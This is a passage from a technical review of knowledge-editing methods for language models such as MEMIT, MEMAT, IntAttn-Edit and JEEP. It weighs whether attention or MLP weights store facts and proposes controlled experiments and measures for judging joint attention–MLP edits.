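|---|---|---|---|---|
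| 1,000 | 96.1% | 96.8% | 80.1% | 78.9% |
| 5,623 | 94.5% | 96.0% | 74.2% | 70.8% |
| 10,000 | 92.8% | 93.5% | 71.4% | 68.6% |

Edit success barely changed because it was already above 99%. Generalization rose slightly, but locality fell by more, and the overall score fell at every size. Li and colleagues suggest that changing $W_O$ strengthens the patterns for extracting similar facts and damages the patterns for extracting unrelated ones.

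A simpler explanation is that writing $\delta^a$ as well makes the whole edit larger. When PMET's way of spreading edits over layers made bigger changes to MLP weights alone, generalization also improved and locality got worse. The ablation therefore doesn't show that attention weights are a worse place for facts. It also doesn't include an edit to $W_O$ alone.

### MEMAT's corrections to head outputs

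Tamayo, Gonzalez-Agirre and colleagues (2025), in *Mass-Editing Memory with Attention in Transformers*, add a step after MEMIT. They worked with Ǎguila-7B, a model for Catalan, Spanish and English based on Falcon-7B, and tested facts in Catalan and English. Their method, MEMAT, has three stages:

1. MEMIT writes the new facts into MLP layers.
2. For every head, a small classifier tries to tell from the head's output whether a statement ends in the old object or the new one. The best heads reach about 80% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.
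3. Gradient descent finds one correction vector for each of the 16 best heads, trained on all the new facts together, to make the new answers more probable.

With a correction $\omega^h$ for a selected head $h$, the head's contribution becomes

$$W_O^h\,(z^h + \omega^h) = W_O^h z^h + W_O^h\,\omega^h$$

MEMAT leaves $W_O$ unchanged and adds a term that is the same for every prompt, so the term acts like a bias. It can't link the Space Needle to Paris and the Colosseum to London, because it adds the same vector for both.

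Another experiment supports this. Tamayo and colleagues saved the corrections from one set of facts, used MEMIT to write a different set into the original model, and then added the saved corrections. The results below are for 1,000 facts, with training and testing in Catalan. The margin is the average probability of the new answer minus that of the old one, on reworded prompts.

| Method | Generalization | Margin | Locality |
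|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 88.3% | 40.4 points | 70.5% |
| MEMAT | 89.6% | 47.9 points | 71.8% |
| MEMAT, corrections from other facts | 90.1% | 51.1 points | 72.7% |

Corrections from other facts worked at least as well as the model's own. Tamayo and colleagues conclude that MEMAT improves the model's grasp of what it already contains rather than inserting the facts again. That seems right, though the mechanism is unclear. Locality also rose slightly, so the corrections don't simply favour newly inserted objects everywhere. They may make the model more confident in whichever answer it already rated more likely, which would raise the margin much more than the success rates.

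MEMAT is therefore evidence that adjusting attention outputs can help an MLP edit, but not that attention weights can hold the new facts. The choice of heads may also matter less than the classifiers suggest. MEMAT selects heads in much the same way as an earlier method for making models more truthful, and Wang and Veitch found that random heads often worked just as well for that purpose.

### What a successful edit shows about storage

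The worked example never specified $W$, because the formula works whatever the matrix contained before the edit. If an edit to $W_O$ succeeded on its own prompt, that would therefore be almost no evidence about whether attention had stored the fact.

Meng and colleagues make a more demanding argument. They applied ROME at many combinations of layer and token and found that edits generalized best in the middle layers at the last subject token, where MLPs also had the largest effects in tracing. They take this match as confirmation that they had found where the facts are stored. But the match is between averages over many facts. When Hase and colleagues compared layers fact by fact, a strong tracing effect at a layer did not predict a better edit there. Middle layers may be good places to edit simply because they come after the model has assembled the subject's name and before later attention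 heads read it.

Hase and colleagues also looked for a connection between tracing effects and editing success by changing the definition of an edit. In one variant, the model had to give the original answer despite noise added to the subject, much like restoration in tracing. Tracing effects had some relation to editing success in that variant, but the choice of layer was still a far better predictor. Tracing therefore seems to measure something other than how well a layer can be edited, and tracing a fact to early attention in Qwen doesn't by itself identify the best attention layer to edit.

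Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) challenged the inference in another way in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* They applied the same kinds of editing methods to grammar, such as the agreement between a determiner and its noun ("this book" but "these books"), and could change the model's grammatical behaviour as well. They also found that factual edits often fail to carry over to the reversed statement or to synonyms. They argue that MLP weights hold patterns that affect which words the model produces, but that these patterns don't amount to knowledge.

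The grammar result is weaker evidence against the storage view than it may seem, because MLPs could store both facts and grammar. The failures to carry over are stronger evidence, because a model that has stored a changed fact should use it in more than one wording. But they show that the new entry is narrow, and the original fact could still have had a richer entry in the same weights.

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* that an edit request specifies the answer to only one or a few prompts. Many different models satisfy the request, and they can behave differently on all other prompts. Which of these models the edit produces depends on the editing method, such as which layer it changes, and on details such as the optimization settings.

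MEMIT, for example, can satisfy an edit request by teaching the model that the Space Needle is located in Paris, or by teaching it to say "Paris" whenever the Space Needle comes up. Ye and colleagues tested edited Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on other relations of the edited subject, and the models ranked the inserted object above the right answer in 70% to 75% of cases. The rate was 18% to 21% when the prompt kept the relation and changed the subject. An edit to $W_O$ could have the same problem or a different one, depending on where it takes its memory key.

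Failed edits are hard to interpret too. Ye and colleagues found that edits that do badly when a model completes an unusual sentence can support fluent reasoning when a recent chat model answers the same kind of question in conversation. The result depended strongly on the model's general ability. AttnEdit's poor generalization in GPT-2 XL may therefore be partly due to a weak model and a narrow test, as well as AttnEdit's limits on weight changes. It doesn't show that attention weights can't hold a usable fact.

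## Editing attention and MLP weights together

The least-squares formula works on both an attention block's output matrix $W_O$ and an MLP's $W_{out}$, so an editing method can apply it to both and divide the change between them. Liu and colleagues do this in IntAttn-Edit, which they built on their trace of Qwen2.5-7B. They present it as the first editing method to update both kinds of block. That claim holds at most for complete methods, since Li and colleagues had already edited $W_O$ in one of PMET's ablations, and Tamayo and colleagues had extended MEMIT with corrections for attention heads.

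### How IntAttn-Edit divides an edit

The method has five steps:

1. Trace a sample of facts and choose the attention layers and MLP layers to edit. The two sets of layers can differ.
2. For each new fact, collect the memory keys: the hidden activations in the chosen MLP layers and the joined head outputs in the chosen attention layers.
3. Calculate an update for each matrix with MEMIT's batch formula. Each layer aims to supply the missing output divided by the number of layers still to edit.
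4. Add up the tracing effects over all attention layers and over all MLP layers, and calculate attention's share of the total, the balance factor $\alpha$.
5. Multiply the attention updates by $\alpha$ and the MLP updates by $1-\alpha$, and add them to the weights.

In symbols, the last two steps are

$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_l LD_{attn}^{(l)}}{\sum_l LD_{attn}^{(l)} + \sum_l LD_{MLP}^{(l)}}$$

$$W_O' = W_O + \alpha\,\Delta_{attn}, \qquad W_{out}' = W_{out} + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta_{MLP}$$

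where $LD^{(l)}$ is the share of the lost logit difference that comes back when the researcher restores layer $l$. If the attention effects add up to 3 and the MLP effects to 7, $\alpha$ is 0.3.

| Setting | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Balance factor $\alpha$ | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Attention layers | 2–4 | 3–6 |
| MLP layers | 4–8 | 4–8 |

By the method's own measure, attention accounts for 30% of the effect in Qwen and only 10% in Mistral. These values fit poorly with the claim that attention and MLPs are equally critical to storing knowledge.

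The balance factor $\alpha$ also inherits the weaknesses of tracing. An attention block that only gathers the tokens of a name could receive a large share of the edit, and a different tracing procedure would give a different share. Calculating $\alpha$ from the severing results that Choe and colleagues reported for the smaller Qwen-2.5-1.5B gives about 0.09.

Each model also has a single share $\alpha$ for all facts. The best share probably varies by relation, because the evidence that attention stores facts is much stronger for capitals than for other relations.

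### Results for 100 to 500 edits

Liu and colleagues wrote batches of 100, 300 and 500 facts into each model, drawn from zsRE and from WikiData counterfact, a set of false facts. An edit counts as successful only if the new answer is the model's top prediction. AlphaEdit restricts each update to directions that should not change existing knowledge. The next table gives edit success in percent.

| Model and test set | Edits | IntAttn-Edit | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
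|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, zsRE | 100 | 92.70 | 91.66 | 85.10 |
| | 300 | 87.75 | 84.29 | 73.16 |
| | 500 | 86.15 | 83.58 | 57.49 |
| Mistral, WikiData counterfact | 100 | 92.52 | 90.18 | 80.34 |
| | 300 | 84.48 | 78.86 | 48.60 |
| | 500 | 77.81 | 72.16 | 38.71 |
| Qwen, zsRE | 100 | 96.98 | 95.43 | 96.87 |
| | 300 | 93.96 | 91.44 | 94.98 |
| | 500 | 92.10 | 91.06 | 86.89 |

IntAttn-Edit beats MEMIT in every row, by 1.0 to 5.7 points. The largest gains are on WikiData counterfact with 300 or 500 edits. IntAttn-Edit's lead over AlphaEdit is much larger on Mistral, but AlphaEdit does so badly there that its settings may not have suited the model.

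Portability and locality also improve slightly. These are the percentages after 500 edits:

| Model and test set | Measure | IntAttn-Edit | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, zsRE | Portability | 55.42 | 54.22 | 37.83 |
| | Locality | 34.40 | 32.76 | 21.06 |
| Mistral, WikiData counterfact | Portability | 45.96 | 43.12 | 23.58 |
| | Locality | 35.93 | 32.75 | 16.66 |
| Qwen, zsRE | Portability | 56.32 | 54.74 | 52.17 |
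| | Locality | 34.44 | 32.53 | 29.74 |

The portability gains are hard to interpret because much of the score seems not to depend on whether the edit worked. On zsRE, ordinary fine-tuning of Mistral scored about 49% on portability even though only about 40% of its edits succeeded. Locality is the share of predictions on unrelated prompts that stay the same. Taken at face value, the locality scores mean that about two-thirds of those predictions changed after editing with either IntAttn-Edit or MEMIT.

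The baselines beat IntAttn-Edit in several cases. AlphaEdit had higher edit success in Qwen after 300 zsRE edits (94.98% against 93.96%), contrary to the paper's claim that IntAttn-Edit had the best success on zsRE at every batch size. On WikiData counterfact with Qwen, IntAttn-Edit reached 97.92%, 95.76% and 94.33% as the number of edits grew, but it came second in edit success after 100 edits and in portability after 500. MEMIT's generated text was very slightly less repetitive in Qwen after 300 and 500 zsRE edits. Fine-tuning preserved unrelated predictions in Mistral much better (about 46% on zsRE and 60% on WikiData counterfact), mainly because it changed so little. Only 26% of its edits on WikiData counterfact succeeded.

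Liu and colleagues also varied $\alpha$ on zsRE, and both models had their highest edit success and portability at moderate values. Giving attention a larger share slightly improved locality and fluency but lowered edit success and portability. The results for $\alpha = 0$, which edits only MLPs, and $\alpha = 1$, which edits only attention, appear only in a supplement (Appendix B.2). The MLP-only result matters most because it comes from the same implementation. MEMIT's score is a weaker substitute if the two implementations differ in any other setting.

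### How the attention update changes the MLP update

In Qwen2.5 and Mistral, each MLP reads the residual stream after the attention block in the same layer has added to it. Its memory key is therefore

$$k_l = \sigma\big(W_{in}\,\gamma(h_{l-1} + a_l)\big)$$

and an edit to $W_O$ changes $a_l$, which changes $k_l$. It also changes the keys in all later layers. The formula for the MLP in the IntAttn-Edit paper leaves out $a_l$, which hides this dependence within a layer.

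In the earlier two-entry example, the protected keys had $C = \text{diag}(4, 1)$, the fact's MLP key was $(1, 1)$, and the update $r\,(0.2, 0.8)$ added exactly the missing output $r$. If an attention edit shifts the MLP key to $(1, 0.5)$, the same MLP update adds only $0.6r$, even on the original prompt.

An editor can avoid this by editing attention first, then rerunning the model to collect the new MLP keys. For the key $(1, 0.5)$, the formula gives $r\,(0.5, 1)$, which again adds exactly $r$. But the MLP edit now depends on the attention edit. If a reworded prompt doesn't trigger the attention edit and the MLP key stays at $(1, 1)$, the MLP adds $1.5r$ instead of $r$.

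With Qwen's settings, the editor can finish all the attention updates before starting on the MLPs, because no edited attention layer comes after the first edited MLP. In Mistral, the edited attention and MLP layers overlap. An attention edit in layer 6 changes the keys for the MLPs in layers 6 to 8, while MLP edits in layers 4 and 5 change the input to attention in layer 6, so the editor would have to alternate between attention and MLP updates, layer by layer. Liu and colleagues say the two kinds of block are edited in parallel, and the main paper doesn't give an order for the updates.

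The order also affects the size of the edit. MEMIT measures the missing output again after each layer, so later layers make up for anything that earlier ones failed to add. Suppose that IntAttn-Edit multiplies each MLP update in Qwen by 0.7 before it moves on to the next layer. If each update otherwise adds exactly what it should, the share still missing after five layers is

$$\Big(1-\tfrac{0.7}{5}\Big)\Big(1-\tfrac{0.7}{4}\Big)\Big(1-\tfrac{0.7}{3}\Big)\Big(1-\tfrac{0.7}{2}\Big)\Big(1-0.7\Big) \approx 0.11$$

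The MLPs then supply 89% of their target. The shares would be 70% only if the editor first computed the complete edit at full size and then scaled all the updates together. The next table applies the same reasoning to the other cases.

| Part of the edit | Share of its target, scaled at the end | Share of its target, scaled layer by layer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, attention (3 layers) | 30% | 46% |
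| Qwen, MLPs (5 layers) | 70% | 89% |
| Mistral, attention (4 layers) | 10% | 19% |
| Mistral, MLPs (5 layers) | 90% | 98% |

If each target is large enough to produce the new answer on its own, scaling layer by layer makes the combined edit to Qwen 1.35 times as large as intended. IntAttn-Edit may therefore change the model more than MEMIT does, even though its two shares add up to one.

### When a joint edit would help

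Suppose that an edit has one part in attention and one in the MLPs, and that a reworded prompt triggers only 20% of the attention part but 90% of the MLP part. A gap in this direction is plausible, because attention's memory keys probably vary more with the prompt. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the rewording receives

$$0.3 \times 20\% + 0.7 \times 90\% = 69\%$$

of the intended change, compared with 90% from an MLP-only edit. Whenever the attention part carries over less well than the MLP part, moving some of the edit into attention weakens it on reworded prompts. A joint edit must have some other advantage to make up for this.

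A joint edit could have an advantage if attention supplies the old answer independently of the MLPs. Capitals are the best candidates for this. Suppose an editor makes Lyon the capital of France, and Paris starts 8 points ahead of Lyon in the model's raw scores. Information written by MLPs provides 5 of these points, and the other 3 come from an attention head whose own weights link France to Paris. A full edit moves the scores 10 points towards Lyon. The joint edit makes 3 points of that change in the head's output weights and 7 in the MLPs.

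| Prompt | Paris's lead before editing | MLP-only edit | Joint edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | Adds 10, Lyon leads by 2 | Adds 3 + 7, Lyon leads by 2 |
| Rewording that triggers 20% of the attention part and 90% of the MLP part | 8 | Adds 9, Lyon leads by 1 | Adds 0.6 + 6.3, Paris leads by 1.1 |
| Prompt that doubles the head's output and triggers 90% of the MLP part | 11 | Adds 9, Paris leads by 2 | Adds 6 + 6.3, Lyon leads by 1.3 |

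In the last row, the head attends twice as strongly to "France", so it adds 6 points for Paris instead of 3. The MLP-only edit can't offset this increase, but the joint edit can, because a linear update to $W_O$ grows in proportion to the head output that triggers it. The numbers are invented, and real effects on the scores aren't simply additive, but the example shows that the same joint edit can be better on one prompt and worse on another.

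This advantage exists only if the editor changes the heads that supply the old answer. IntAttn-Edit changes attention in layers 2 to 6 at most. The heads that Elhelo and Geva found for capitals were mostly in middle and upper layers, and the heads that brought back old answers in Xie and colleagues' experiments were in late layers. IntAttn-Edit probably leaves most of these heads unchanged, but none of this evidence comes from early heads in the two models it edits.

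The old fact may also survive in MLPs, as Holmov and colleagues conclude. An attention edit would not remove the fact from the MLPs, but it might outweigh it.

Liu and colleagues justify editing attention by saying that it reduces the outdated knowledge an MLP-only edit leaves behind. None of their four measures tests this directly. Edit success on an ordinary prompt shows that the new answer is more probable than the old one, but the old one may still be nearly as probable.

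### What should the attention layers write?

According to *EngramEdit* (2026), the editor finds an MLP's target output by searching for a change that would make the model predict the new object.

For attention, the IntAttn-Edit paper defines the memory key as the joined head outputs and the memory value as

$$v_{attn} = W_O\,k_{attn}$$

This is what the block already outputs. Putting it into the update formula makes the missing output $V_1 - W_O K_1 = 0$, so the update is zero. The experiments must have used a different target, which the main paper doesn't define.

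The editor could search for an attention change and an MLP change separately, each large enough to produce the new answer alone. Taking 30% of one and 70% of the other would then add up to roughly one full edit. It could also search for both changes together, as PMET does, but then the model needs all of both. Suppose that attention should supply 4 points and the MLPs 6. Scaling them gives

$$0.3 \times 4 + 0.7 \times 6 = 5.4$$

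points out of 10, which could leave the old answer in the lead. A balance factor therefore makes sense for some kinds of target and not for others.

It is also unclear why the method improves on MEMIT, because raising $\alpha$ both adds an attention edit and shrinks the MLP updates. The smaller MLP updates could improve locality on their own. In PMET's experiments, smaller MLP updates raised locality but lowered generalization. IntAttn-Edit raised both edit success and locality, which smaller MLP updates don't obviously explain. They still could, since 500 facts written at once interfere with each other and smaller updates may interfere less. A run with the MLP updates at 70% and no attention edit would help separate the two effects, but the main paper doesn't report one.

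The size of the gains doesn't clearly follow attention's share either. After 500 zsRE edits, IntAttn-Edit led MEMIT by 2.57 points in Mistral and 1.04 points in Qwen, even though attention's share is three times as large in Qwen. After 100 edits, the lead was smaller in Mistral (1.04 points) than in Qwen (1.55). Qwen had less room to improve in both cases. The largest gain in edit success, 5.65 points, came from Mistral on WikiData counterfact, where IntAttn-Edit scales the attention updates to a tenth of full size and the MLP updates to nine-tenths. Either change seems small for such a gain, so a difference in implementation is worth ruling out.

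Even if attention is responsible, IntAttn-Edit's attention update may, like MEMAT's reusable head corrections, help in a general way that isn't specific to the new facts. Tamayo and colleagues trained MEMAT's corrections on 1,000 facts, then reused them while inserting up to about 10,000 other facts. MEMAT stayed ahead of MEMIT on every measure as the number of facts grew. Finding the corrections took 25 minutes of GPU time, compared with 3 hours for inserting 1,000 facts with MEMIT.

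### JEEP edits two groups of MLP layers

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion*, introduced another joint editor, JEEP. "Joint" here means editing low and high layers together, and JEEP changes only MLP matrices in both groups. One of its ablations does edit attention, though, and is a better controlled comparison than the one between IntAttn-Edit and MEMIT.

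Shi and colleagues object that tracing shows how a model recalls the old answer, while editing requires knowing where the model treats the old and new answers differently. They ran 10,000 prompts through LLaMA-7B, projected the residual stream onto the vocabulary after each layer, and recorded each answer's rank.

- In low layers, the old answer rose in rank at the last subject token, while the new one barely moved.
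- In middle layers, both answers rose sharply at the last token of the prompt.
- In the early high layers, the old answer continued to gain at the last token, while the new one fell back.

They attribute the rise in middle layers to attention. Since attention there promotes any answer that fits the relation, they conclude that an editing method need not change it. Chughtai and colleagues likewise found relation heads that promote many countries whatever the subject is. But in average ranks, heads that promote every suitable answer could hide heads that favour the old answer in particular.

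JEEP searches for two hidden-state changes at the same time, one at the last subject token in a low layer and one at the last prompt token in a high layer. It limits the size of each change, with a tighter limit in high layers because changes there affect the prediction more. It then updates the MLPs in the low layers, followed by those in the high layers. The next table gives results in percent for LLaMA-7B after 10,000 edits from a version of CounterFact.

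| What the editor changes | Edit success | Generalization | Locality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low MLPs only | 98.4 | 80.6 | 76.3 | 84.1 |
| High MLPs only | 89.8 | 56.6 | 60.7 | 66.3 |
| Low and high MLPs (JEEP) | 99.8 | 85.4 | 75.7 | 85.9 |
| Low MLPs and high attention | 99.0 | 86.6 | 73.8 | 85.2 |
| Low and high MLPs, with separate searches | 98.2 | 83.3 | 72.5 | 83.3 |

Adding high attention layers to the edit raised generalization by 6 points over editing low MLPs alone, but lowered locality by 2.5 points. Adding high MLPs instead produced most of that gain with less damage to locality. So attention weights can help in a joint edit, but in this experiment MLP weights in the same part of the model did slightly better overall. PMET's ablation with $W_O$ showed the same trade-off between generalization and locality.

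Some of JEEP's gain over editing low MLPs alone may come from its use of PMET's square-root rule, which makes larger updates in the low layers. The low-MLP variant's scores are identical to MEMIT's in the main results, which suggests that it divided the missing output evenly, as MEMIT does. With MEMIT's rule, JEEP scored 85.4% overall, so the square-root rule, rather than editing a second region, probably accounts for about 0.5 points of JEEP's 1.8-point lead over the low-MLP variant.

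In the variant with separate searches, Shi and colleagues found the change for the low layers and wrote it into the weights before searching for the change in the high layers. The overall score was lower than for editing the low layers alone, because locality fell by 3.8 points. They conclude that the two edits interfere. IntAttn-Edit could have the same problem if it finds its attention and MLP targets separately.

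A joint search also has a drawback, because the editor must then write both changes in full. When Shi and colleagues searched for the two together but wrote only the low-layer change, the overall score was 81.9%, below the 84.1% for an edit that targeted only the low layers from the start. When they wrote only the high-layer change, the score fell to 40.0%. A balance factor would leave out part of each change.

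### Work on joint edits in 2026

*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) supports the view that associations are harder to write into attention than into feed-forward layers. It inserts simple associations that make token B likely wherever token A occurs. An insertion succeeds only if B reaches the top ten where A occurs, B does not rise elsewhere, and prediction loss on other text increases by less than 10%. Edits to a single feed-forward unit passed this test on nearly every trial once they were strong enough, at every depth up to layer 8. Attention edits needed about eight times the strength and succeeded only at scattered depths.

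In one comparison, a feed-forward edit and an attention edit both moved B to first place where A occurred, but the feed-forward edit raised the loss only from 3.173 to 3.181, while the attention edit raised it to 3.501. The paper attributes the difference to dilution, since an attention head averages values across positions and so weakens a change to the value at one position. Editing attention worked when the edit changed the attention pattern along with the value.

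In the attention layers, IntAttn-Edit changes only $W_O$, so the original queries and keys still determine the attention pattern. The edit can still work on the original prompt despite dilution, because its memory key is the averaged output the head produces, and the formula makes the update large enough for that key. Dilution becomes a problem when a different prompt changes the average. Editing the attention pattern as well might make the attention part of the edit more reliable, but the closed-form update can't change the pattern.

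There is also more reason now to doubt the choice of early attention layers. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) cites four studies from 2025 as evidence that edits to deeper layers, including their attention blocks, can work better than edits to early MLPs. It also cites recent work showing that MEMIT's method of spreading the missing output over layers is not optimal. IntAttn-Edit uses this method in both attention and MLP blocks. Cao and colleagues' attribution results also point to later attention layers. Comparing early and late attention edits directly, with the MLP edits held constant, would show whether IntAttn-Edit's tracing identified the right layers.

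Other recent editing methods still change only MLP weights. *DOW-KE* (2026), for instance, optimizes the weights of several layers directly, without first fixing a target for each layer, but it edits only feed-forward matrices. The same approach could in principle include $W_O$. This would avoid the problem that no attention target has been defined, and the optimization could determine how much to change each block without a fixed balance factor.

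A reproducibility study of AlphaEdit appeared in 2026, but there seems to be no independent replication of IntAttn-Edit. Anyone replicating it from the main paper would have to choose the attention target, the order of the updates and the point at which to apply $\alpha$. Each choice could change the result by as much as the reported gains.

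## Testing whether the joint edit makes a difference

IntAttn-Edit edits attention, but it also shrinks the MLP updates and may differ from MEMIT in other settings, so a higher score than MEMIT's doesn't show that editing attention helped. A better experiment would write the same facts into the same model under several conditions, changing one thing at a time.

### Four conditions on the same facts

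| Condition | Attention matrices ($W_O$) | MLP matrices ($W_{out}$) |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | Original | Original |
| MLP-only | Original | Edited |
| Attention-only | Edited | Original |
| Joint | Edited | Edited |

All four conditions should share the same code, prompts, random prefixes and sample of protected memory keys. The researcher should choose the layers, the balance factor $\alpha$ and the other settings on a separate set of facts, and put equal effort into tuning each condition. Otherwise the joint edit could score higher just because its settings were better tuned.

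The test should use facts that the unedited model answers correctly when the prompt doesn't contain the answer, so that there is an old answer to replace. These should include capitals, where the evidence for storage in attention is strongest, and a second group of facts that no head's OV matrix seems to contain. If attention weights supply the old capitals, a joint edit should help more with capitals than with the second group. There are only about 200 countries, though, and testing several false capitals for the same country doesn't give independent results.

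The researcher should first make one edit at a time and restore the original weights after each, because facts written together interfere with one another. Later, the researcher can test batches of edits to show how the method performs in practice.

### Controls

| Control | What the editor does | Explanation it rules out if the joint edit still does better |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled-down MLP edit | Multiplies the MLP updates by $1-\alpha$ and leaves attention alone | The gain comes from smaller MLP updates |
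| Equal total weight change | Scales an MLP-only edit to the total size of the joint edit | The gain comes from the size of the whole edit |
| Extra MLP layers | Edits additional MLP layers in place of the attention layers | Any additional layers would have helped |
| Random attention layers | Edits attention layers picked at random | Any attention layers would have done as well as those that tracing picked |
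| Attention updates from other facts | Pairs each MLP edit with an attention update for an unrelated fact | The attention part is a general correction, like MEMAT's |

To match total size, the researcher adds up the squares of all the weight changes and takes the square root. Suppose that the full MLP updates have size 10, the full attention updates have size 6, and $\alpha$ is 0.3. If the editor scales everything at the end, the joint edit has size

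$$\sqrt{(0.7 \times 10)^2 + (0.3 \times 6)^2} \approx 7.2$$

so the control is an MLP-only edit at 72% of full strength. However, equal changes to the weights needn't have equal effects, because the inputs to $W_O$ and $W_{out}$ differ in size. It is safer to run the MLP-only edit at a range of strengths, such as 50% to 150%, and plot edit success against damage to other facts. If the joint edit has higher success than every MLP-only edit that does the same damage, its size can't explain the gain.

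In Qwen2.5-7B, IntAttn-Edit changes attention in layers 2 to 4 and MLPs in layers 4 to 8, so the extra-layers control could edit the MLPs in layers 2, 3 and 9 in place of the attention edits. This control slightly favours the MLPs, since an MLP output matrix has more weights than $W_O$. The joint edit could well do worse than the control, as JEEP's attention variant scored lower overall than its edit to high MLP layers.

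Randomly chosen layers are also a strong baseline. When Hase and colleagues predicted how well ROME would edit a fact in GPT-J, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and adding it to the choice of layer raised the total only to 94.8%. So tracing gives almost no help in choosing the layer, even though the choice matters a great deal. The control should use perhaps ten random sets of attention layers from all depths, so that one unusual draw doesn't decide the result.

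Each random set also needs its own optimized edit. When Wang and Veitch steered attention heads with vectors calculated directly from the heads' activations, heads selected by a probe did far better than random ones ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$). The advantage largely disappeared when they optimized the intervention for each set of heads. Reusing settings tuned for the traced layers could therefore make random layers look worse than they are.

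### Calculating the interaction

Edit success is a yes-or-no result, so it hides how far an edit moved the model. A finer score is the new answer's logit minus the old one's:

$$s = z_{new} - z_{old}$$

A positive score means that the model prefers the new answer. Suppose that one fact has these invented scores:

| Condition | Score | Change from no edit |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | −4 | |
| MLP-only | 3 | +7 |
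| Attention-only | −1 | +3 |
| Joint | 5 | +9 |

If the two effects simply added up, the joint edit would score −4 + 7 + 3 = 6. It scores 5, which is 1 less. This difference is the interaction:

$$I = s_{joint} - s_{MLP} - s_{attn} + s_{none} = 5 - 3 - (-1) + (-4) = -1$$

A negative interaction means that the two edits together achieve less than the sum of what each achieves alone. Editing attention still helps here, since the joint edit beats the MLP-only edit by 2 points. The two edits might replace the same information, or the attention edit might shift the memory key that triggers the MLP edit. Normalization could also shrink the effect of two large additions to the residual stream. None of these explanations depends on where the model originally stored the fact, so the sign of the interaction isn't evidence about storage.

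The calculation works only if the joint edit contains the same updates as the two separate edits. An edit with $\alpha = 0.3$ should be compared with an attention-only edit at 30% strength and an MLP-only edit at 70%. If the editor recalculates the MLP update after changing attention, the measured interaction also includes the effect of that recalculation. It therefore makes sense to measure the interaction with fixed updates and use recalculated ones to find out how well the method can perform.

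Probabilities are a poor substitute for logits here. If the model had only two possible answers, the four scores would correspond to probabilities of about 0.02, 0.95, 0.27 and 0.99 for the new answer. Adding the separate effects would then predict a probability of 1.20, and the apparent interaction of −0.21 would arise mostly because probabilities can't exceed 1.

Single-token answers are easiest to score. For longer answers, the researcher can sum the tokens' log probabilities, but later tokens may be easy to guess from earlier ones. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, point out that a model that has read "Massachusetts" may continue with "Institute of Technology" regardless of the question. This bias cancels out of the interaction if it is equally strong in all four conditions.

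### Behaviour to measure

Each version of the model should go through the same tests. These are examples for an edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris.

| Behaviour | Example | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "Tourists who want to see the Space Needle should fly to" | Whether the model answers Paris |
| Neighbouring facts | The location of another Seattle landmark, or the Space Needle's height | Change from the unedited model |
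| Dependent facts | The country the Space Needle is in | Whether the model answers France |
| Reversion under misleading context | "Seattle" repeated before the question | How often the model answers Seattle |
| Use of a document | A passage that places the Space Needle in London | How often the model follows the passage |
| Many successive edits | The original question after 10, 100 and 1,000 further edits | Whether the model still answers Paris |
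| General ability | Mathematics problems and instructions | Change from the unedited model |

A negated prompt, such as "The Space Needle is not in", is a useful addition to the rewordings. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* gives an example in which models tended to produce the same answer whether the edit or the test question contained "not". A model that answers "Paris" to both the original and negated prompts has probably learned to say "Paris" after the building's name rather than learned where the building is.

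The usual locality scores, which check whether neighbouring facts survive an edit, can miss a lot of damage. Liu, Xu and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer 2,000 of zsRE's locality questions before any edit, and only about 33% of its answers matched the dataset's. Under teacher forcing, the model predicted 40.6% of answer tokens correctly on the questions where its answer had matched and 37.6% on the rest, so the score hardly depends on whether the model knows the answer.

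They also made 2,000 MEMIT edits with different settings of $\lambda$, which controls how strongly the editor protects old facts. On CounterFact, reducing $\lambda$ by a factor of 10,000 lowered the usual locality score only from 89.7% to 87.1%, but the share of prompts on which the edited and unedited models had the same top prediction fell from 95.4% to 74.1%.

The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two methods. On zsRE, PMET had a better token score than MEMIT (47.8% against 43.3%), but the PMET-edited model's top prediction matched the unedited model's for only 13.1% of prompts, compared with 46.0% for MEMIT. Liu, Xu and colleagues recommend comparing the edited and unedited models directly, using the overlap between their most likely tokens and the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ.

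These measures use only the first token after the question, so a change in style can be mistaken for lost knowledge. The exact-match score on zsRE rose from 0.2% before editing to 5.1% after MEMIT, probably because the edits made the model answer more briefly rather than because it learned new facts. Checking a sample of complete answers would help distinguish changes in style from changes in knowledge.

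In their IntAttn-Edit results, Liu and colleagues give no scores for the unedited models. If their locality score compares answers with the dataset rather than with the unedited model's answers, 34% on zsRE might be close to what the model scored before any edit.

**Dependent facts.** *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) automatically generates questions about related facts and finds a significant gap between performance on the edited facts and on the facts that depend on them. Cao and colleagues also test other names for the subject and two kinds of multi-step question.

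Another test is to ask the edited model for the relation. In *Assessing Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Relation Perspective*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2023) changed Lyon's twin city from Beirut to Manila, for example, then asked how Lyon and Manila were related. After ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, the new object led the old one by 98 percentage points on the ordinary question, but the corresponding lead on the relation question was only 0.17 points.

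This would not have shown up in the success rate, because ROME passed the relation test 96% of the time. An editor whose own edits succeeded only 30% of the time also passed it 83% of the time, so researchers should record the margin as well.

Wei and colleagues suspect the poor transfer comes from leaving attention layers unedited. They base this on causal tracing and did not edit any attention weights. The poor transfer may also come from ROME's update, which is designed to make the model output "Manila" when the input contains "Lyon", not to make it output "twin city". A joint edit would support their explanation if it raised the margin on relation questions more than the extra-MLP control did.

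**Misleading context and documents.** Xie and colleagues built their test set from edits that had already failed, so a new experiment should use an unselected sample. It should also include prompts that repeat a third city, such as London, before the question. If a joint edit lowers the number of "Seattle" answers but not the number of "London" answers, it has probably weakened the old fact. If both fall by the same amount, the edit may just have made the model copy less.

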